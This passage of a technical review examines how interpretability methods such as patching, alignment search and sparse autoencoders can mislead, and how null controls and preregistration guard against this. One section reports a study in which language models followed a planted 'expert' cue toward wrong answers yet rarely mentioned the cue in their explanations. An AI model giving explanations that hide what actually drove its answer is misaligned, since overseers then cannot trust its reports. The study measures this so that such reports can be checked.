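Only h₃ carries the input to the output, because the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the input with 5. The difference in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, has changed h₂ from 0 to 2.

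They found the same effect in GPT-2 on unfinished sentences that name two people and then mention one of them again. If Mary and John are out shopping and John hands someone a drink, for example, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They used DAS to find a direction in the MLP of layer 8 that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching it removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds. But when they took out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, patching removed only 13.5 percent, and patching all of the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened the preference. They also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist even if the MLP has learned nothing.

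In the residual stream after the same layer, the direction found by DAS passed the corresponding test. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so the model now usually favoured the wrong name. With the supposedly irrelevant part of the direction removed, the reduction was still 127.5 percent. Information about the position of the names therefore does seem to pass through this direction.

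Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They applied the test to h₃ in the copying network, the one route that is supposed to be genuine. The output weights map part of this direction to zero as well, and removing that part cuts the effect of the patch by 80 percent, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test can therefore reject a correct explanation. They also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with about 70 percent for their own search in the residual stream. They would have read the lower figure as a failure to find anything. Log odds can exaggerate a small effect. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, half the preference has gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended log odds in their original paper, arguing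 that several components often contribute to one answer and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it.

Wu and colleagues are right that the test can reject a correct explanation, but the result in the MLP is still a problem for claims about use. They would regard a well-supported case of a dormant pathway as a discovery about the network's latent structure. But a claim about use has to describe what the network does on ordinary inputs, not just what it could do.

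### When a part has more effect than the whole

A simpler check is to compare the patched part with the whole hidden state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from the puzzle that directions found by DAS often change the output more than replacing the entire state does. Let Δ be the difference between the two hidden states, and let w describe how strongly the log odds respond to each entry. For small changes, patching along a direction d has an effect of about

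(w·d)(d·Δ).

Adding this up over a complete set of directions at right angles to each other gives w·Δ, the effect of replacing the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together move the output in the opposite direction. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), replacing the whole state has an effect of 1, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21. The effect is larger because the patch also changes the second entry, which is the same for both inputs.

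Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually rewards a larger effect, so it tends to select directions that change the output more than replacing the whole input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models at the last hidden state before the output, where replacing the whole state is equivalent to replacing the input. Directions trained in the usual way typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of replacing the input, depending on the model. When they trained directions from the same starting points to match that effect, the result was typically within 3 percent of it. The excess from the usual training persisted on new examples because the learned shift works on those too.

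They then tested six small models at 18,221 combinations of layer and position. DAS had significantly more effect than replacing the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 combinations, DAS changed the output although replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another position. Most of these effects were small. Overall, freezing the attention weights removed about 58 percent of DAS's excess effect, so the learned directions often work by drawing attention to a position that the model would otherwise largely ignore.

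If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that is therefore not evidence that researchers have isolated a property more cleanly. This applies even to the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, which had an effect of 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole state. Feucht and colleagues also trained DAS in the usual way, so their accuracies for months need the same comparison. Their patches between sums and months are harder to explain as a product of training, because they learned the directions separately for each task and so training never rewarded a patch that carried a sum into a month question.

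### Alignment maps that can fit anything

DAS looks for variables along straight directions, but a variable might lie on a curve. Allowing any reversible map between the hidden states and the algorithm's variables would cover that case. However, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, some such map will match almost any network to any algorithm. They reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John even with language models whose weights were random.

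If a test uses a finite list of questions and every question has a different hidden state, the map can work like a lookup table that assigns each state whatever values the algorithm needs. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. A perfect score is informative only when the map is too simple to do this, for example because it is restricted to a few directions and so is unlikely to succeed on new questions by accident. But that restriction assumes something about how the network stores its variables, and the score cannot confirm that assumption. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a remark by Sutter and colleagues that even a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, perhaps because the map has learned part of the task itself.

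In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, and seven did not test whether such an assumption might be false. The ten papers were hand-picked, and a follow-up on 30 papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so neither sample shows how common the problem is. For patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: that the identified parts include every route to the output, that the patch opens no new route, and that the score measures the behaviour in question.

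### Compensation and unnatural hidden states

Ablation can miss something that the model uses. As Makelov and colleagues recount, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that when researchers remove one component of a language model, later components that are normally inactive can take over its function. GPT-2 has such backups for the task with Mary and John. If a model stays accurate after an ablation, it may still use the removed component in every ordinary run. Researchers can look for compensation by recording how later components change after the ablation, or by holding those components at their original values.

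Engels and colleagues set the rest of the hidden state to its average partly because of compensation. But the model would probably never produce the edited state, which combines an ideal point on a circle with an average of everything else. Later layers learned to process ordinary hidden states, so their response to unusual ones may reveal little about how the model normally works. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite 2026 work by Grant and colleagues in which interventions pushed hidden states outside their usual range and activated hidden pathways.

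A recorded state is safer, but it can still form an unusual combination with the states around it. If the hidden state for "April" replaces the one for "January" at a single position, neighbouring positions may still contain traces of January. In one model, Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the states at two words of a film review and changed the output about 1.2 times as much as replacing the whole review did. Replacing every position in a layer avoids such mixtures, but it does not show where the information is.

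Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how natural an edited state is. Earlier work had found that ordinary hidden states tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect on later layers. Gupta's team found seven such regions around the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B, one for each day, with more sensitive areas between them. Ordinary text may not produce states in those sensitive areas. However, part of the pattern came from the scores of the weekday names, and the team acknowledges that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a natural state.

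### Necessity, sufficiency and dose

An ablation tests whether the model needs a particular part. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the total, whose output vectors overlapped unusually strongly with the directions DAS had found for the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent. General damage to the model could also cause such a fall, so the evidence is stronger when researchers predict a more specific error and then observe it. Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. When the team removed only those two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

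A sufficiency test keeps the part and removes its alternatives. With the 28 neurons intact and every other neuron in that MLP set to zero, accuracy on sums was 86 percent. The 28 neurons can therefore make most of that MLP's contribution to the sums, provided the rest of the model is intact. Most of the remaining errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons that handle these. The circle edit by Engels and colleagues is also a sufficiency test, because they left the circle in place and averaged out everything else. It therefore shows that the plane is enough to convey the month, but not that the model needs it.

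A dose-response test varies the size of an edit and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Gupta and colleagues found jumps between weekdays, which fails this test because equal steps round a continuous ring should change the output by roughly equal amounts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported a smooth response, with distances along such a curve matching distances between the resulting output distributions. According to Gupta and colleagues, this happens only near the output, at layer 28 of 32, where the hidden state translates fairly directly into scores for the answers. Moving the weekday's hidden state at layer 2 on the same questions again produced jumps.

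Comparisons between directions need edits of equal length, because a large enough edit in almost any direction will change the output. To test whether the ring encodes the time of day, Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's hidden state up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally long edit in a random direction changed it by less than two minutes. They also derived a direction outside the ring from phrases for early and late times, and an equally long edit along it moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore responds to some edits of this length, but hardly to those along the ring. Without the other edits, the small effect along the ring could have meant that the edit was too short. Equal length is an imperfect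 standard, because the same distance may be ordinary along a direction in which hidden states vary a lot and extreme along one in which they hardly vary.

Feucht and colleagues applied a similar test to the sum. They used the circles that their probes had found in plain addition to set the sum in month questions. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers largely matched the target sums across the whole range, although the probes had not been trained on month questions. But the team had to make the signal ten times its normal strength, which suggests that these circles alone may not be enough to override the rest of the computation.

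## How often do the methods find structure that is not there?

Using a method where there is nothing to find can show how easily it misleads. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes an experiment, first presented in 2009, in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. The scanner divides its image into about 130,000 small blocks, or voxels, and the software tests each one for a change in signal when a photograph appears. At the common threshold of p < 0.001, about 130 voxels should pass by chance. The team found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

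Both disappeared when the team corrected for multiple comparisons, using one method that limits the chance of any false positive and another that limits the expected share of false positives among the results. No voxel remained significant under either method, even when the team raised the limit from 5 to 25 percent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an early Google language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the hidden states within each sentence. They then tested whether each principal component in each layer correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some correlations reached p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to survive such a correction.

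A simple probe on the same hidden states also did better than guessing, and a correction does not remove that result. The random network still gives each word its own fixed vector, so "wonderful" and "terrible" change the average in different ways, and the probe can learn which changes go with good reviews. The hidden states therefore contain information about sentiment, even though the untrained network learned nothing about it.

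### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways a finding can go wrong. One is estimation error, where the result depends on the particular sample, the random starting point or the number of tests, as with BERT's uncorrected correlations. Another is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, a researcher who fits only straight lines to the months will always get a best line, but it will put December and January at opposite ends even though they are consecutive.

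Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the results equally well. For example, causal scrubbing does not show whether layer 18 holds the sum or the month. The last failure is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. The probe on the random BERT measures what a classifier can read from the hidden states, so reporting that the network computes this information is a mistake.

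More data and proper corrections reduce only estimation error. These experiments don't measure what share of published findings is false. To estimate that, someone would have to rerun a representative sample of published analyses with the controls they lacked.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many of the tests on random networks concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes

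z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching number in z is its strength. The function f sets most of these strengths to zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_j|,

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance. A variant called TopK simply keeps the k largest strengths. For the Google model Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers, a typical dictionary has 73,728 entries, of which perhaps 160 are active for any one token.

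Researchers hope that each entry matches one feature the model itself uses. Nobody has a list of those features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. The simplest is the share of variance the reconstruction explains. In automated interpretability, one language model describes an entry after reading texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Sparse probing tests whether one entry, or a handful, can identify a concept such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether swapping some entries can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

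### Similar scores for trained and random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. The interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, the team kept the trained weights but replaced the input vectors with fresh random noise at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. Scores then fell to about the level of guessing.

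This control suggests that the high scores come from sparse structure already in the input. If the input is a sparse sum of features, Dz, plus noise, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z plus noise, which is a sparse sum of the same features in new directions. The team's small simulations suggest that random layers with nonlinear functions also preserve this structure and may strengthen it. An SAE on a random transformer can therefore find an entry for a particular word, and a language model can easily describe that entry.

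Heap and colleagues were able to separate the trained and random models with a different measure, the entropy of each entry's activity, which reflects how widely that activity spreads over different tokens. An entry that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. The team concludes that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but that a high average interpretability score does not show that they do.

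### Similar scores for trained and random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, built by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

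The SAEs found almost only the most common features. In the team's distribution, the most frequent 9 percent of features make up about 59 percent of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing nearly all the rare ones. Rarity doesn't fully explain the missed features, because a variant of TopK called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features even when all were equally common, while still explaining about 67 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them under the same condition.

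On real hidden states, the team compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. One kept the dictionary directions fixed at their random starting values, and another did the same for the encoder, which determines when each entry is active. The third, "soft-frozen", let each dictionary direction move only while its cosine with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best restricted version scored 0.87 for interpretability (0.90 for the ordinary SAE), 0.69 for sparse probing (0.72) and 0.73 for causal editing (0.72).

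Each of these figures is the best of three, so they overstate how well the random versions perform. The soft-frozen version, which had the best editing score, is also not very random. A direction of length 1 can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a learned component of length 0.6, although unrelated directions have a cosine close to zero. The editing score was about 0.55 with a fully random dictionary, but tightening the cosine limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the soft-frozen score only to 0.68.

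The team compared trained and restricted SAEs 30 times on each of three measures, across three layers in two models. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 for probing and 20 for editing, so training does improve the scores. But a random dictionary can score so close to a trained one, especially in probing, that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. A dictionary with 73,728 entries is bound to contain some that correlate with a given concept by chance.

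Noise in the scores may be part of the problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. On the single-entry version of the same probing benchmark, two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five lowers this threshold to 0.004, so repeating the comparison on it would be more informative.

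Two other benchmark scores, which measure how deleting selected entries affects probes, did worse in Chanin's audit. When the top 500 entries were deleted, the scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs from three random starting points each. On several measures, the best-scoring design was different for each starting point.

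### The case for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues criticise the scores but do not conclude that SAEs fail in general. The strongest recent defence is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which assumes that hidden states are sparse sums of fixed features. It proves that if those features occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that reproduces every hidden state exactly must use at least twice as many entries as the original features would for some states. For example, someone who replaces "tree" and "sidewalk" with the single word "sidewalktree" needs a second word, meaning "no sidewalk", to describe a tree in a field.

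The theory also predicts that small SAEs will find the most common features, and that larger ones will keep those and add progressively rarer ones. The preference for common features in Korznikov and colleagues' data would then be an expected stage as SAEs get larger, although their SAEs already had as many entries as there were features.

The researchers tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the entries in the 4,096-entry SAEs had matches in SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their entries. For principal components, the shared percentage was mostly zero and never above 15. Earlier studies had found that broad entries split into narrower ones in larger SAEs. Here, some broad entries disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned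 in the largest SAEs.

Dictionaries that had stayed close to their random starting directions would be unlikely to match like this, so the result is evidence that SAEs find something stable. But it doesn't show that the model learned what they find, because the entries for single words in Heap and colleagues' random transformers might recur just as reliably. Running the same comparison on a randomised embedding model would settle the question.

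Theory also suggests that how well sparse coding recovers features depends on the model's capacity. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that sparse coding can recover individual features under certain conditions, including that the network has enough neurons for the number of features it needs. With too few neurons, the network has to distort the features, and recovery generally fails. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is hard to check whether it has enough neurons.

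Artificial data will remain useful for this reason. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a larger test set in which features are correlated and form hierarchies, as they probably do in language. They regard it as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails on data built from sparse features is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four types of SAE on it, and TopK again recovered the features best.

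### Which rival explanation does each control remove?

The common null controls differ in how much of the original system they leave in place.

| Null control | What stays the same | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The model and its hidden states | The method fits any labelling this well |
| Random directions | The model and the size of the edit | Any change of this size has this effect |
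| Random rotation of the hidden states | All distances and angles | The pattern does not depend on individual neurons |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | The words and the architecture are enough |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | The above, plus what the embeddings learned | The embeddings already contain the property |
| Early checkpoint | The architecture, the text and some training | The structure appears before the model can do the task |
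| Fresh noise for each token | The trained weights | The score is high even without consistent input |

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and Gröger and colleagues' shuffled captions belong to the first row. Shuffled labels would not have exposed the mistake with the probe on the random BERT. Shuffling destroys the real link between the words and the sentiment, so the probe would still have done better on the true labels. Exposing the mistake requires a comparison with other random networks.

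The p-value formula for a permutation test also works with random networks, with each network replacing one shuffle, so 20 networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. These networks don't need training, and rotating hidden states or shuffling labels takes even less compute.

### Controls that are too weak or too strong

A random network is too weak a control if the model can beat it for an uninteresting reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example from research on whether models contain a map of the world. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160m, and compared the results with those from 100 versions of the model that had trained embeddings but random blocks. The probe reached an R² of 0.45 on the embeddings alone, but only 0.38 after the random blocks, because those blocks had scrambled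 some of the information. A block that did nothing would have preserved the 0.45 and beaten the control. The trained layers scored slightly above 0.45, but they need to be compared with the embeddings as well as with the random blocks.

A Llama model with random weights is also a weak control for the circle of months. Its vectors for the months would be unrelated, so a circle in calendar order would easily beat it. Simple word embeddings are a better control for a claim about arithmetic, because they also contain the circle.

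A random network can also be too strong a control, because it preserves a lot of real information. When the researchers probed the trained BERT for sentiment, every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it can be read from the individual words and is preserved by random layers. The control tests what training added, so it is the wrong test for a claim that the property is merely present.

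A trained model may differ from its untrained starting point because of the scale of its weights, not because of anything it has learned about language. Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with two kinds of random model, one using Pythia's original weights before training and the other using new weights drawn with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The redrawn models resembled the trained ones more closely. The team suspects this is because training changes the typical size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

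### When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

No null control can choose between two explanations that both beat it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, so A = X and B = X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

Y = A or B.

One researcher claims that the network works through A, sets B to 0 to test this, and finds that the output is still correct for every input. Another claims that it works through B, sets A to 0, and also finds that every output is correct. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because both explanations are equally simple and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

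A new intervention does help rule out explanations. If A is set to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. The same test with B refutes the explanation that uses only A, so the remaining explanation includes both nodes.

Interventions don't always show which algorithm a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for each of the two cases in which the inputs differ.

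The team first listed the 85 parts of the network that could each do the task alone. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The team then started from two different algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 mappings, including at least one for each algorithm, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 percent, meaning that every swap of internal values produced the answer the algorithm predicted. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps concerns the same ambiguity, but here the mappings were simple enough to list.

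The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the numbers. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

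These networks are tiny, and researchers can't do the same counts for a language model, so nobody knows how severe the problem is there. The problem matters less to an engineer who only wants to predict or control an output, because any explanation that works will do. To claim that a model uses a particular algorithm, researchers need a test for which the candidate explanations predict different results. If they can't find one, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation they haven't ruled out. Feucht and colleagues found such a test for Llama's handling of months when they patched activations from month questions into plain sums.

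## How can a claim be given a way to fail before the data are seen?

A sceptical reader of Feucht and colleagues' patching results might ask whether a success rate of 40 percent, instead of over 60, would also have supported their claim, and whether an answer of 114 should count as the predicted 14. Researchers who decide such questions after seeing the data can make many different results look like confirmation. To preregister a study, they record these decisions beforehand in a plan that nobody can change unnoticed.

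Psychologists adopted preregistration after a large project in 2015 repeated published experiments. Statistically significant results had been reported in 97 percent of the original studies, but appeared in only 36 percent of the repetitions. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that research on language models is even more exposed to this problem, because another run takes seconds and costs cents. She tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a number mentioned earlier pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite. Her experiments concern behaviour, but studies of model internals have the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a flip rate of about 0.73 for claims about a circuit in GPT-2 when the analysis changed in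 defensible ways. The team had drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome.

### What the plan has to fix

A plan needs at least eight entries.

- The claim, preferably with a rival that predicts a different result.
- The site: the model version, layer, token position and hook point. The rule for choosing the site must not use the outcome of the test. If researchers pick the layer where an intervention works best, its success there is no longer a test.
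- The measure that decides the question, such as the share of patched runs that give the predicted answer.
- The null control, including the number of shuffles or random directions.
- The smallest effect that counts. With enough data, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant.
- The sample: how many prompts, which of them count as independent, and when to stop.
- The exclusions, including what happens to unreadable answers. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) counts them as wrong and never drops them.
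- The reading of each outcome. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), every possible result had a prewritten conclusion, and the researchers could not lower a threshold afterwards.

Researchers can also require the controls to give the expected results before they look at the main result. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) adopted this rule after a faulty pipeline had produced significant results where there was no effect. It does not interpret the main measure if a control that should show no effect lies two or more standard deviations from the null average.

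### Development, selection and test data

A single held-out set is often not enough, because researchers have to make many choices before the final test. They build the method on a development set and can change anything after looking at that data. They then use a selection set to make the few remaining choices, such as which layer to use. After that, they freeze everything and analyse the test set once. If the test fails, they can't repair the method and try again on the same data.

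Related items must stay in the same set. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, studied whether Gemma-4-31B, when given small text puzzles, represents the path it does not choose. Each puzzle came in 16 variants, so Sion assigned all the variants of a puzzle to the same set. Early checks also showed that in all 300 pilot puzzles, the state the probe was supposed to find was the one with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could have found it without representing any path. Sion changed the target before recording any activations.

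### Does an explanation draw on the cause of the answer?

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied these rules to a question about how models explain their own answers. A model might reuse whatever produced the answer, or it might make up a plausible reason from the answer alone. To create a known cause, Eftekharizadeh began each multiple-choice question with a sentence claiming that an expert had settled on a particular wrong option. In Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 percent of cases. These low rates don't show that the explanations were made up from the answer alone, because a model could use the cue while explaining its answer without mentioning it.

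A computer-generated code assigned each question to the development set (202 questions), the selection set (298) or the test set (1,616). Eftekharizadeh then tried three kinds of evidence that researchers often offer for a claim of use, each with a control for a different rival explanation.

Attribution is a way to find a few components that account for most of an effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 highest-ranked components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components of the same kind and layer. But components that help to produce any fluent text would also rank highly, so the control repeated the comparison on separate questions. To pass, the ratio had to be at least 2 and the effect had to be at least twice its own spread. The ratio was 1.85 and the effect was 0.57 times its spread, so neither criterion was met.

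Transport means patching hidden states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the explanation's first word by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Control states, from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option, moved it by 0.189. The effect therefore hardly depended on the cue, and Eftekharizadeth traced it to patches at the wrong token positions. After a correction, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with a 95 percent interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

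These two methods failed during development, on one small model. Only the third, recovering a direction, reached the test set. Eftekharizadeh estimated a vector for each option letter from the change in the hidden state when the cue named another option. Differences between these vectors predicted the change on new questions with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. Eftekharizadeh then erased the hidden state's component along such a direction and measured the effect on the explanation. The controls were erasing a random direction that matched the general spread of the hidden states, and erasing a direction fitted the same way after scrambling which options the cues had named.

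The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where the R² was 0.95. Erasing the direction had 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the cue, and clearly more than erasing a random direction. But the scrambled-label directions reproduced 61 to 76 percent of this effect with edits of about the same size. The plan required the upper end of the 95 percent interval to be below 50 percent, so the claim failed. A researcher with only the random control would probably have reported a success. The scrambled control is also imperfect, because scrambling changes which pairs of options occur together in the fitting data.

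A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh tested it later under the same rules. This time the successful intervention replaced the component along the direction instead of erasing it. Its effect was only 0.047 percent of the effect of changing the cue, but it met the criterion against both controls with all three random seeds. However, the edits along the cue direction were larger than those in either control, and twelve times as large as those along the random directions. The scrambled directions produced 16 to 23 percent of the cue direction's effect with edits 36 to 39 percent as large. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, equal edits would have produced roughly 40 to 65 percent, which could easily have exceeded the 50 percent limit. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so the model may have been responding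 to the disagreement. Eftekharizadeh reports both alternative explanations with the pass and did not rescale the edits afterwards.

A test set is used to check whether an effect found on the selection set holds on other data. In the same model, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection set, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test set, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

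### Numerical bars and whether they can be missed

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) turns such rules into a pipeline called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and test it blind on models they have not examined. They then intervene, using controls and edits of different sizes. Finally, they check whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

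Bugaud tried the pipeline on Elman networks, which are simple networks that read a sequence one step at a time. The mechanism concerned entries of the hidden state that do not vary with the input. The blind prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, and all 393 interventions on the mechanism broke it as predicted. Bugaud considered 15 hypotheses, and 13 failed their preregistered thresholds, which shows that the thresholds were demanding. Researchers can train hundreds of small networks for a blind test, but those studying Llama-3.1-8B have only one model. They can test their claims on new prompts, and perhaps on other model families, but these are different tests from a blind prediction on new networks.

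A numerical threshold can also be impossible to miss. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four bars for a complete explanation of a small transformer that matches brackets:

| What McCann compared | Bar |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the explanation and the model | Average divergence below 0.0001 |
| Their weights, after alignment | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 |
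| Predicted and measured effects of ablation | Correlation above 0.99 |

The explanation was a tidied version of the trained network, so its weights were bound to match. The method for predicting the effects was also mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements, apart from small numerical errors. Only the first bar tested anything, and the explanation failed it, with a divergence 1.74 times the limit. When McCann used one network to predict effects in others trained separately, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann states all of this openly, but a reader who saw only "three of four bars passed" would have been badly misled.

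Eftekharizadeh's plan has a similar weakness. One of its rules required each control's effect to be at most 10 percent of the effect of changing the cue. No cue direction had an effect above 0.28 percent, so the controls were very unlikely to break the rule.

### How many prompts and shuffles?

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose a patch should produce the predicted answer in 60 percent of runs and a control patch in 30 percent. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the number of prompts needed in each arm is about

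n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.6 − 0.3)² = 39.2,

or roughly 40. If the patch works only 45 percent of the time, the difference is half as large and the study needs about 160 prompts per arm. Researchers also have to allow for exclusions. Eftekharizadeh needed 154 usable questions for one model, expected to lose an eighth, and therefore planned for at least 176, which became 200.

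The formula assumes independent prompts, which prompts built from twelve months are not. If the model handles August unusually well, it will probably do so in every question that starts from August. With m prompts per month and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes for the same month, N prompts are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, the usual 144 questions are worth 45. Ten different wordings of each give 1,440 prompts, but these are worth only 58, and no number of wordings can raise the figure above 60. Comparing the patch and the control within each month recovers some of the loss, because a month that is easy for one is often easy for the other.

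Ignoring dependence can also produce false discoveries. Sion first counted a pair of puzzles as a success if the probe was right about both, and assumed that this would happen by chance in a quarter of pairs. But the correct answer switched between the two puzzles, so a probe that gave them opposite answers, with no information about which was which, would get both right half the time. In a simulation of this case, the original rule produced a false discovery every time. Before recording the data, Sion replaced it with a test that treats each family of puzzles as one unit.

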